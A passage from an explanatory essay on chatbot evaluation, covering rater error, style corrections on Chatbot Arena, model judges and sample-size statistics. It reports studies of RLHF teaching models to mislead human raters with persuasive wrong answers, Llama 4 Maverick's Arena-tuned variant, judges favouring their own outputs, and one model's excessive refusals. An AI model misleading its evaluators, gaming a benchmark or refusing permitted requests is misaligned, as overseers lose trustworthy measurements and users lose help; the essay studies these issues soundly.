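| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative answers, where Hosking and colleagues found the most. The researchers found errors in 24.6% of authoritative answers and 12.5% of cautious ones, but they checked only about 60 answers per instruction. The difference is about 1.6 standard errors, so the authoritative answers may not have been worse. It is much clearer that the crowdworkers missed more errors in the authoritative answers. In those answers, the researchers found errors eleven times as often as the crowdworkers did, compared with less than twice as often in the cautious ones. The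 researchers acknowledge that their own counts are not strictly unbiased.

The crowdworkers earned £0.60 per pair of answers and a median of over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes looking for seven kinds of error in each pair.

Overall ratings, which came from different crowdworkers, were even less sensitive to accuracy. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a refusal lowered an answer's score far more than a factual error did. Ratings of quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive, but the instruction to sound authoritative also raised quality ratings slightly.

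### Does training on human approval make this worse?

Companies train chatbots partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, learns to predict how people rate answers, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If people rate persuasive errors highly, this training could make the chatbot's errors more persuasive.

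Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two 7-billion-parameter models. One picked between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on ratings of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

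The raters were 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and earned more if they were right.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
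| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the models more correct. The raters spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, up from 540), so they hadn't become lazier. Some faulty programs passed all the tests the raters wrote.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training had serious flaws. The code cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 87% of the questions. The reward model did not see the passage, so it could reward an argument for being plausible but not for being correct. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters can't check everything, but their paper doesn't mention this.

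Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, but used full passages, a newer model and a prompt that asked for reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, but had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that the missing text was the main obstacle to learning. They repeated only one of the three settings and did not use human raters.

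The evidence that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading is therefore weaker than the table suggests. But the flaws concern how the models learned, and the table also measures how well the raters judged the answers. Experienced people with money at stake accepted between 30% and 70% of the wrong answers, whatever had made those answers persuasive.

Error rates like these can hide a large difference in capability. Suppose A answers 80% of questions correctly and B 50%, and raters approve 90% of the correct answers from either model. If they also approve 40% of A's wrong answers and 70% of B's, which are more persuasive, the approval rates are

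A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

The models tie, and no number of additional raters of this kind would separate them.

### Llama 4 Maverick on Arena

Meta's choice of style affected a public ranking in April 2025. When it released Llama 4 Maverick, Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). That score put it ahead of GPT-4o and just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Users then noticed that the version they could download was a different one.

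Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were longer and more heavily formatted than the public version's, and frequently used emoticons. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April.

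The drop in rank looks larger than it was, because many models in between had similar scores. It also doesn't prove that style alone won the votes, since the two versions may have differed in other ways. But anyone who chose Maverick for its rank got a version that voters liked much less.

### Giving raters the means to find errors

The most direct remedy is to help raters see the errors. In the example above, suppose better-equipped raters approve only 10% of wrong answers from either model. A's approval rate falls to 74% and B's to 50%, so 24 points of the 30-point gap in capability become visible.

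Expertise helps only if raters have time to use it. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment could consult the passage, but it was about 3,750 words (5,000 tokens) long. Reading it would take 15 minutes at 250 words a minute, and the raters had only three minutes. The people who established the correct answers had no time limit. An evaluator can save raters' time by marking the relevant paragraph or supplying a reference answer. For programs, it makes sense to provide a full set of tests, since raters typically wrote only a few, while the experiment's programming benchmark had an average of 34 per problem.

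Asking raters about accuracy separately from overall preference helps but is not enough, because one judgment influences the other. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being off topic does not make an answer false or inconsistent. Checking for errors also influenced overall scores, which were more closely related to errors when the same people had just checked for them. It is therefore better to have different people judge accuracy and overall preference.

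In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) had crowdworkers, experts and models compare deliberately flawed answers. The raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. When raters scored accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, the models' judgments of accuracy improved, but the crowdworkers' did not improve significantly.

Checking facts properly is expensive, so an evaluator with a limited budget can have experts check a random sample of the answers and use ordinary raters for overall preference.

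### Correcting scores for length and formatting

If the votes already exist, an evaluator can estimate how much style affected them. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method known as *style control* on Chatbot Arena. Like the site's later correction for answers on the left, it adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that A wins becomes

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + s)/400))

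where d is A's lead in score and s is the advantage it gets from style:

s = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + c₃z₃ + c₄z₄

Here z₁ measures how much longer A's answer is than B's. The other three z values compare the number of headings, bold passages and lists. Each c is the number of rating points that one unit of difference adds. The fitting program can separate the scores from the c values because a model may write more than its opponent on one prompt and less on another.

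The differences are relative. If the two answers have L_A and L_B tokens, the length difference is

(L_A − L_B) / (L_A + L_B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The program then rescales each feature so that one unit is one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference between two answers.

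LMSYS published its coefficients in natural log-odds. Multiplying them by about 174 converts them to rating points. Each win rate in the table is for an answer that is one unit ahead on the listed feature, when the models are otherwise equal.

| Feature | Coefficient | Rating points | Win rate | Coefficient if length is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 43 | 56.2% | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 5 | 50.8% | 0.111 |
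| Headings | 0.024 | 4 | 50.6% | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 3 | 50.5% | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. A model whose answers were usually one unit longer than its opponents' could gain about 43 points from length alone. Only 56 points separated the top 30 models on all prompts in LMArena's November 2025 analysis.

The last column shows that a coefficient doesn't measure only what voters like. Lists seem to be worth 19 points if the program leaves out length, but only 5 if length is included. Answers with lists tend to be longer, so without a term for length, the coefficient for lists includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length likewise includes the effect of anything else that longer answers tend to have.

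The correction moved several models a long way:

| Model | Rank on all prompts, before and after | Rank on hard prompts, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The two small models fell most in the corrected ranking. GPT-4o mini's high rank had surprised many people, as OpenAI had built it to be cheap rather than to match the best models. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* looked at individual comparisons and found that GPT-4o mini used lists and line breaks distinctively, but also that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused too many requests. The four style features don't measure refusals, so the corrected ranking still includes whatever GPT-4o mini gained from refusing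 less often.

#### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the correction to emoji and tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each model's tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users jokingly ask a chatbot to insult them.

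These win rates don't isolate the effect of tone, because cheerful models may also write longer or better answers. In the full correction, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, while the coefficient for length stayed at 0.238. The correction lowered Llama 4 Maverick's experimental version and Grok-3 in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7. The coefficient for the number of emoji was nearly zero (−0.004), so emoji probably don't explain Maverick's votes.

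#### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a model judge compares each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. It measures the difference in length as

tanh((L_A − L_B) / σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of these differences. The function tanh levels off towards 1. A difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of three as 0.995, so making a very long answer even longer hardly changes the correction. Unlike Arena's measure, this one treats 520 and 500 tokens the same as 40 and 20.

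Dubois and colleagues (2024), who developed the correction, tested it by telling one model to be either concise or verbose. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when verbose. The correction narrowed this range to 41.9% to 51.6%. Across many models, it also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The higher correlation means closer agreement with Arena voters, who also prefer long answers, so it is not evidence of greater accuracy.

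### Is good presentation part of quality?

A clear layout helps people find what they need, and a chatbot that explains its answer may be more useful than one that doesn't. The uncorrected score is therefore the better measure of which chatbot people will like. The corrected score estimates which chatbot people would prefer if both wrote answers of the same length and format.

For a test of capability, the more serious objection is that correcting for length can also remove credit for accuracy. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be correct. If longer answers win partly because they are more often right, the correction attributes some of that success to length and removes it. It would then understate the real advantage of a model that gains accuracy by working through a problem.

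LMSYS acknowledged this problem and planned randomised trials. An evaluator who controls the prompts can run a simple one by giving both models the same word limit on a random half of the prompts. If one model's lead disappears under the limit, length was probably responsible, though experts would have to check whether the shorter answers had also lost correct content. The limit should apply only to the final answer, because it can otherwise be unfair to a model that needs more space to reason.

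Style control also misses some kinds of style, such as a confident tone. An answer can sound confident without being longer or having more headings, and in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, confidence made errors harder to notice.

Correcting for style can remove an advantage that raters gave to style, but even a perfect correction would not make votes a test of accuracy, because raters can't reward accuracy they don't notice. Suppose A and B write answers of equal length in the same format and tone, and raters can't tell that half of B's are wrong. The style terms are all zero, so the models still tie after the correction. It therefore makes sense to report scores with and without the correction, and to measure accuracy separately.

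### Using a model as the judge

A model judge is cheap and doesn't get tired. Model judges became popular after Zheng and colleagues (2023) compared GPT-4 with human raters in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of the comparisons in which both picked a winner, while two people agreed with each other on 81%.

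The result shows that GPT-4 could predict what people would prefer, but not that either was right. A judge that agrees with people who overlook errors may overlook the same errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reported that model judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures such as tests of world knowledge.

#### Separate scores or pairs

Whether a model judge is consistent depends heavily on what the evaluator asks it. In September 2026, Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 scores that nine model judges had given on a scale from 0 to 5. Anand calculated how reliable the ranking from a single judge could become if the evaluator kept adding prompts. The upper limit is

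reliability = V / (V + J)

where V is the variance in quality between the chatbots, as measured by all the judges together, and J is the variance that arises because individual judges favour particular chatbots. More prompts average out the luck of which questions come up, but they don't change J. If one judge consistently likes a certain chatbot more than the other judges do, it will also do so on the next thousand prompts.

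| Prompts and type of judgment | Limit with nine judges as the reference | Limit with six current judges as the reference |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, separate scores | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| AlpacaEval 2, separate scores | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Arena-Hard, separate scores | 0.79 | 0.92 |

The nine models included an older one and a deliberately weak one, so the last column is a better guide to current practice. Even so, asking judges to choose between two answers worked better. In a smaller experiment, four judges compared 12 systems with GPT-4o mini. V was 0.0801 and J was 0.0011, so the limit was 0.0801/0.0812, or 0.986. This figure rests on only 11 systems because some results were missing, but the lower end of its confidence interval, 0.934, is still above every value in the table.

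The wording and format of a separate score also matter. Anand first scored MT-Bench answers with a general instruction, then with the benchmark's own instruction, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On matched data, the limit rose from 0.62 to 0.80. Anand changed all three at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

Highly reliable ratings can still reflect a preference for style. If all the judges like long answers, they will agree that a long-winded chatbot is better, and the formula will count this shared bias as part of V, the real difference. Anand's result shows that pairwise judges give consistent rankings, but not that the rankings are valid.

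Judges in pairwise comparisons also tend to favor the answer they see first. A chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. Two equally good chatbots would therefore score about 54.3% and 45.7% if one always came first. The effect is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published win-rate comparisons that Anand collected. It also varied between chatbots and reached 25 points in one case, so subtracting a fixed amount would not reliably correct it. The evaluator should run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

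#### Which model to use

The best chatbot isn't necessarily the best judge. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, May 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about scientific papers, medical research and company reports. In each pair, one conversation was sound and the other had a single planted flaw, such as an invented answer or a contradiction of something said earlier. The flawed turn had to match the others in tone and length, so that style wouldn't give it away. Judges got credit only if they identified the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw.

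Gemini 3.1 Pro was the highest-rated judge, at 1959, and the lowest-rated had 762. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked 11th, behind some open models and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model from the previous generation. Four new prompts, including one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, did not bring Opus up to Sonnet's accuracy. The paper concludes that switching judges works better than rewriting the prompt, though it tested this on only one model.

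They also found that judges had an advantage on conversations they had written. GPT-5.5, which had generated and checked the original set, ranked second on it. When Opus 4.7 generated a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose from 11th to third, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The task was to find flaws that the model itself had planted, so this is not quite the same as a chatbot preferring its own answers. It is still a good reason not to let a model judge a comparison that includes it or a closely related model.

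RankJudge is limited as a guide to comparing the strongest chatbots. GPT-5.5 planted a specific flaw in each pair, so the correct verdict was known before any judge saw the answers. An ordinary comparison has no verdict known in advance, and the judge has to work out which answer is correct.

### When the judge is no better than the chatbots

A judge that can't answer the questions may reward its own mistakes. Suppose chatbots A and B answer 100 questions with these results:

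| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 60 |
| Only A is right | 10 |
| Only B is right | 20 |
| Both are wrong | 10 |

B is the better model, with 80 correct answers to A's 70. It should win 20 of the 30 questions that only one of them gets right, or 67%. Suppose the judge is a model closely related to A that gets the same questions right and makes the same mistakes. It correctly picks A on the 10 questions that only A gets right, but it also marks A's wrong answers as correct on the 20 that only B gets right, so A wins all 30.

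This is an extreme case, but a judge from another company can have a milder version of the same problem if its training led to similar mistakes. Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. Showing the judge the two answers in both orders doesn't help, because the judge is wrong either way.

With an answer key, the same judge would give B its 20 wins, since matching an answer to the key is much easier than working it out. The judge can be less capable than the chatbots if it can check their answers against a key, a source document or the output of a program. For questions without such a check, an evaluator can have experts compare a random sample of the same pairs without seeing the model judge's verdicts. Someone with time to establish which answer is right should then review the disagreements, because a high rate of agreement can hide mistakes on the hard questions that separate the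 two chatbots.

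## How many judgments are needed, and how to read a tie

Even with hard prompts and raters who notice errors, a test can miss a real difference if it has too few judgments. An evaluator can calculate in advance how many judgments the test needs.

### The formula

Suppose chatbot A's true win rate, excluding ties, is 50% plus a margin δ, and the evaluator collects n decisive judgments. The measured win rate will vary around the true one by chance, with a standard error of about 0.5/√n.

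The test should rarely report a difference between two equal models. At the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator reports one only if the measured win rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. The test should also usually detect a difference that exists. For a sensitivity of 90%, the true win rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond that threshold, so that only one measurement in ten falls short of it. The margin must therefore equal 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors:

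δ = 3.24 × 0.5 / √n

Solving for n gives

n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Because δ is squared, halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments:

| Comparison | True win rate | δ | Decisive judgments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that separate the models well | 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| A score gap of 105 points | 64.7% | 0.147 | about 120 |
| A modest lead | 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
| The 70% prompts diluted to a tenth of the test | 52% | 0.02 | about 6,600 |
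| A score gap of 5 points | 50.7% | 0.007 | about 51,000 |

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own medical answers, calculated that about 114 observations would be enough to detect a win rate of 65% with the same significance and sensitivity. The formula gives a similar number, 117.

With only 100 decisive judgments, an evaluator would detect a true win rate of 56% for A about 22% of the time. Detection would require a measured win rate of about 60% or more, so the test would exaggerate A's lead whenever it found one.

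Lee suggests estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive judgments. In Lee's example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, which leads to the figure of 731. But the standard error of that pilot is 7 points, so the true win rate could easily be 50% or 65%. A pilot can show that a comparison will probably need many judgments, but it is safer to choose n to detect the smallest difference that would matter to whoever uses the result.

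### How large the margins are in practice

Lee applied the formula to 2023 votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six had margins of 0.10 or less, and those six needed a median of about 500 votes. Most pairs needed far fewer, since the median margin across all 34 was 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Lee notes that pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes, so the 34 probably include too many easy cases.

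The leading models are now closer together. In LMArena's November 2025 ranking, 56 points separated the first model from the thirtieth, and it takes about 410 decisive votes to tell even those two apart.

Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. If raters declare a tie 30% of the time, the evaluator needs 731/0.7, or about 1,040, comparisons to get 731 decisive ones. In Lee's data, the median tie rate was 11% among all well-sampled pairs but 21% among those with margins of 0.10 or less. This conflicts with Tang and colleagues' finding that ties depend very little on the gap between two models' ratings. Lee's figures come from few pairs and older models, so it remains unclear how much an evaluator can infer about the models from a high tie rate.

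### Why moving votes between prompts seldom helps

An evaluator who can't afford more judgments may hope to use them better. Each decisive judgment adds evidence roughly in proportion to δ² for that kind of prompt. If the margin is 0.06 on every kind, 731 judgments provide

731 × 0.06² ≈ 2.63

units of evidence, however the evaluator divides them. Moving votes from recipes to programming changes nothing.

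If the evaluator doesn't know where the models differ, moving votes away from recipes can do harm, because the models might differ mainly on recipes. Lee's proof in favour of proportional shares covers this worst case.

Lee also replayed existing votes to see whether screening the kinds of prompt first would help. It didn't help on Chatbot Arena. On MT-Bench, the set of 80 two-part questions, it raised average sensitivity from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both figures are very low, since a test at the 5% level finds a difference 5% of the time even when there is none.

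The proof assumes that the prompts, and therefore the margins, are fixed, so it doesn't apply to an evaluator who replaces the prompts. If harder prompts raise the margin from 0.06 to 0.12, the number of judgments needed falls from 731 to 183.

### Does MT-Bench separate models better?

Lee's claim that MT-Bench's carefully written prompts enlarge the margins gets no support from the paper's own figures:

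| | Chatbot Arena (34 pairs) | MT-Bench (15 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.321 | 0.285 |
| 95% interval for the median | 0.216–0.371 | 0.181–0.403 |
| Margin that a tenth of pairs fall below | 0.082 | 0.047 |
| Pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less | 17.6% | 20.0% |

The MT-Bench margins are slightly smaller on every measure, though the intervals overlap so much that the two sets could easily be equal.

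The claim rests instead on the 1.5-fold difference in how much win rates vary between prompts (a variance of 0.102 on Chatbot Arena and 0.066 on MT-Bench, for pairs that appear in both sets). But almost every Arena prompt had only one vote per pair of models, so the "win rate" on a prompt was either 0% or 100%. If a model had an 88% chance of winning on every prompt, with no variation at all between prompts, single votes would still produce a variance of

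0.88 × 0.12 ≈ 0.106

On MT-Bench, several people judged the same prompt, and averaging their votes removes some of this luck. The 1.5-fold difference may therefore come from the number of votes per prompt rather than the quality of the prompts.

Lee does report one result in MT-Bench's favour. With 50 judgments per pair, the typical difference was 6.6 standard errors on MT-Bench and 3.9 on Chatbot Arena. But the sample counts suggest that this comparison used about 146 Arena pairs instead of 34, so it probably included many pairs with smaller differences between the models. MT-Bench's 15 pairs cover every pairing of just six models. A fair test would have the same raters compare the same two models on both sets of prompts.

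### Judgments that are not independent

The formula treats every judgment as a separate piece of evidence. Five votes on the same prompt are worth less than five votes on different prompts, because a prompt that happens to suit A may bring it several wins at once. A rater who likes long answers will likewise favour the wordier model again and again. If judgments come in groups of m, and the correlation between two judgments in a group is ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

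1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose each rater judges 20 pairs of answers and ρ is 0.05. The required number of judgments then grows by a factor of 1.95, so a test that would need 731 independent judgments needs about 1,430. Lee found almost no such inflation on Chatbot Arena, but checked only for repeated prompts, which were rare, and not for repeated voters.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) simulated how repeated raters affect the number of ratings needed to detect a difference between models. It used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20, and compared a model with a copy that had 30% of its responses altered at random. When the simulation accounted for the batches, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. Rating toxicity is a different task from comparing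 chatbots, so the factor of five may not carry over.

The same formula helps to decide between more prompts and more votes per prompt. If ρ is 0.2 for votes on the same prompt, 500 votes spread over 100 prompts carry only as much information as 500/1.8, or about 278, independent votes. One vote on each of 500 prompts is therefore better for estimating an overall win rate, unless good prompts are scarce. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found instead that as many as 100 ratings per item can be the best use of a fixed budget. But it tested how closely models match the ratings of a pool of people, and in that case extra ratings also make the standard of comparison more precise.

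When groups are unavoidable, the evaluator can calculate *clustered standard errors*, which account for correlation between results in the same group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The test therefore gave only about as much information as a ninth as many independent questions would have.

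More judgments can't remove an error that all of them share, such as the biases of a single model judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found with Chatbot Arena data that ordinary 95% intervals for model judges contained the right value less often as the number of items grew. The intervals narrowed, but the error from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions stayed the same size.

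### Scoring both models on the same questions

A rater who compares two answers to the same prompt already takes the prompt's difficulty into account. When an evaluator scores answers against a key instead, the analysis has to account for each question's difficulty. Suppose chatbot A gets 240 of 300 questions right (80%) and chatbot B gets 225 (75%). If the evaluator treats these as scores on two unrelated tests, the standard error of the difference is 3.4 points. The 5-point gap is then only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance.

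But suppose both models were right on 219 questions and both wrong on 54, while A alone was right on 21 and B alone on 6. The 273 questions on which they agree don't favour either model, and a lead of 21 to 6 on the rest is unlikely to be luck. Comparing the models question by question, which is called *paired analysis*, gives a standard error of 1.7 points, so the same 5-point gap is 2.9 standard errors. Miller recommends it wherever two models have answered the same questions, because it needs no extra data.

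Asking each question several times also helps, because a chatbot may get it right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller calculates that when question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question reduce the variance of a model's score by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the effect of combining repeated answers with pairing on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming tasks. With an unpaired analysis and one answer per task, the smallest difference that could be established between typical models was about 11 points. Pairing and repeated answers together reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

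### Ranking many models

Twenty models form 190 pairs. If all twenty were equally good and the evaluator tested every pair at the 5% level, about nine or ten pairs would appear to differ by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs. This raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.65 standard errors and multiplies the number of judgments needed per pair by 2.3. Naming the few comparisons that matter before collecting the data requires fewer judgments.

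Rankings usually show a confidence interval for each model, and readers tend to assume that overlapping intervals mean a tie. This is too strict. Suppose two models score 1500 and 1516, each with an interval of ±10. The intervals overlap, but if the errors are independent, the interval for the difference is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14

points either way, so the 16-point gap is significant. Wang points out that one interval per model can't describe every pair, since two similar models may be much easier to compare with each other than with a third. An evaluator who cares about a particular pair should analyse that pair directly.

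*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for computing intervals that hold for all the models at once. The method doesn't need the Bradley–Terry assumption, which can distort a ranking if, for example, people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Evaluators can also use it to choose which comparisons to collect so that a limited budget narrows the intervals most.

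First place can depend on very few votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes whose removal would most change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both removed votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below fortieth.

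Such upsets strongly affect scores in the Bradley–Terry model, where one loss to an opponent rated 400 points lower cancels out ten wins. Even so, two votes could reverse the order only because the top two scores were almost identical. The finding is a good reason to distrust the order of two nearly equal models, but not the ranking as a whole. Huang and colleagues deliberately chose the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would rarely have the same effect. They also found that removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games could change which team ranked first, so the problem isn't limited to chatbots.

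On MT-Bench, changing the top model required removing 92 of 3,355 human judgments. Huang and colleagues suggest expert raters and careful prompts as likely reasons it took so many. But the ranking had only six models, so the top two may simply have been further apart.

### Testing whether two models are equivalent

When a test finds no significant difference between two models, the result may be as compatible with a large difference as with none, so it is not enough to conclude that the models are equally good. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, explains how to collect evidence that any difference is too small to matter.

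The evaluator first chooses a bound, the largest margin that would make no practical difference. With a bound of 5 points, for example, any true win rate between 45% and 55% counts as equivalent. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests to check whether the true win rate is above 45% and whether it is below 55%. The models count as equivalent only if the observed win rate is at least 1.645 standard errors inside both limits.

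If A wins 1,040 of 2,000 decisive judgments, its win rate is 52%, with a standard error of 1.12 points. That is 3 points (2.7 standard errors) below the upper limit of 55% and 7 points (6.3 standard errors) above the lower limit of 45%, so both tests succeed. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, here 50.2% to 53.8%, lies entirely between the two limits.

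Combining this with the ordinary test for a difference gives four possible outcomes:

| A's wins | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 of 200 (52%) | 45.1–58.9% | 46.2–57.8% | Undecided |
| 1,040 of 2,000 (52%) | 49.8–54.2% | 50.2–53.8% | Equivalent, with no difference detected |
| 5,200 of 10,000 (52%) | 51.0–53.0% | 51.2–52.8% | A is better, but by too little to matter |
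| 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 53.9–60.1% | 54.4–59.6% | A is better, perhaps by enough to matter |

The first three rows have the same win rate and differ only in the number of judgments. An evaluator who stopped at 200 judgments would have no grounds for calling the models either different or equivalent.

Lakens's sample-size formula, adapted to win rates, gives the number of decisive judgments needed for a 90% chance of establishing equivalence as 2.71 divided by the square of the bound. A bound of 5 points (0.05) requires about 1,080 judgments, slightly more than the 1,050 needed to detect a margin of that size. The 1,080 figure assumes that the models are exactly equal. If A's true win rate is 52%, it is only 3 points below the upper limit of 55%, and the requirement rises to about 2,400.

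Claims of equivalence rarely meet this standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Amogh Singh, 2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed model, one that stores its parameters less precisely to save memory, performs as well as the original. None had a limit, set in advance, on how large a difference would count as negligible. The sample sizes that the paper recommends are also too small, because its formula counts the risk of missing equivalence at only one of the two limits. As a result, a test planned for 80% sensitivity has only about 60%.

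The result of an equivalence test depends on the bound. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. With 100 decisive judgments, that bound would be 16 points, so this approach would give the least sensitive tests the widest bounds. It is better to choose a bound by considering its consequences. For example, with a bound of 10 points, a large enough test could have declared GPT-4 equivalent to GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 won only 59% of their comparisons on Chatbot Arena, 9 points above an even split.

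Two models can also have equivalent average scores without being interchangeable. Amogh Singh compared two compressed versions of the same model on 1,000 school mathematics problems, and their scores differed by only 0.58 points. But only the first model was right on 9.1% of the problems, and only the second was right on 8.5%. A model can also be better on some kinds of prompt and worse on others, and these differences can cancel in the average, so a claim of equivalence holds only for the mix of prompts in the test.

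## Testing whether people achieve more with one chatbot than another

Scoring a chatbot's answers against a key measures its capability, and asking people to vote between answers measures their preferences, but neither method measures usefulness. A chatbot helps only if its user describes the problem well, notices wrong answers and acts on correct ones. A difference between two chatbots can shrink at each of these steps.

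Suppose chatbot A solves 90% of a set of problems when it gets the full text, and B solves 65%. Their users describe the problem fully only 60% of the time, and on the other problems either chatbot is right 40% of the time. Users follow 90% of the right answers and manage to correct 20% of the wrong ones. The chatbots' answers are then right this often:

A: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%

B: 0.6 × 65% + 0.4 × 40% = 55%

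and the users end up with the right answer this often:

A: 0.70 × 90% + 0.30 × 20% = 69%

B: 0.55 × 90% + 0.45 × 20% = 58.5%

The lead has shrunk from 25 points to 10.5. A test with complete questions can also miss a difference. A third chatbot, C, might also solve 90% of the problems from the full text but ask for missing details, and so get 80% of the incomplete ones right instead of 40%. A and C would score the same on the complete questions, but C's users would reach the right answer 80% of the time and A's only 69%.

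### HALIE, an early comparison

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) used a framework called HALIE to compare four language models by what people did with them. Three were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, and the fourth was Jurassic-1 Jumbo from AI21 Labs. In one experiment, 342 crowdworkers each answered half of their multiple-choice questions with help from one of the models and half without, so the models could be compared with one another and with no AI.

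People who used TextDavinci, a large model trained to follow instructions, got 69% of the assisted questions right, compared with 48% to 54% for the other three models. In two of the five subjects, the models ranked differently when people used them than when the models answered alone. On nutrition, for example, the model that scored lowest on its own tied for the best result with users. But each subject had only six questions, and Lee, Srivastava and colleagues note that such reversals were the minority.

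Another 350 crowdworkers spent about half an hour on a crossword with one of the models. This experiment had no group without AI.

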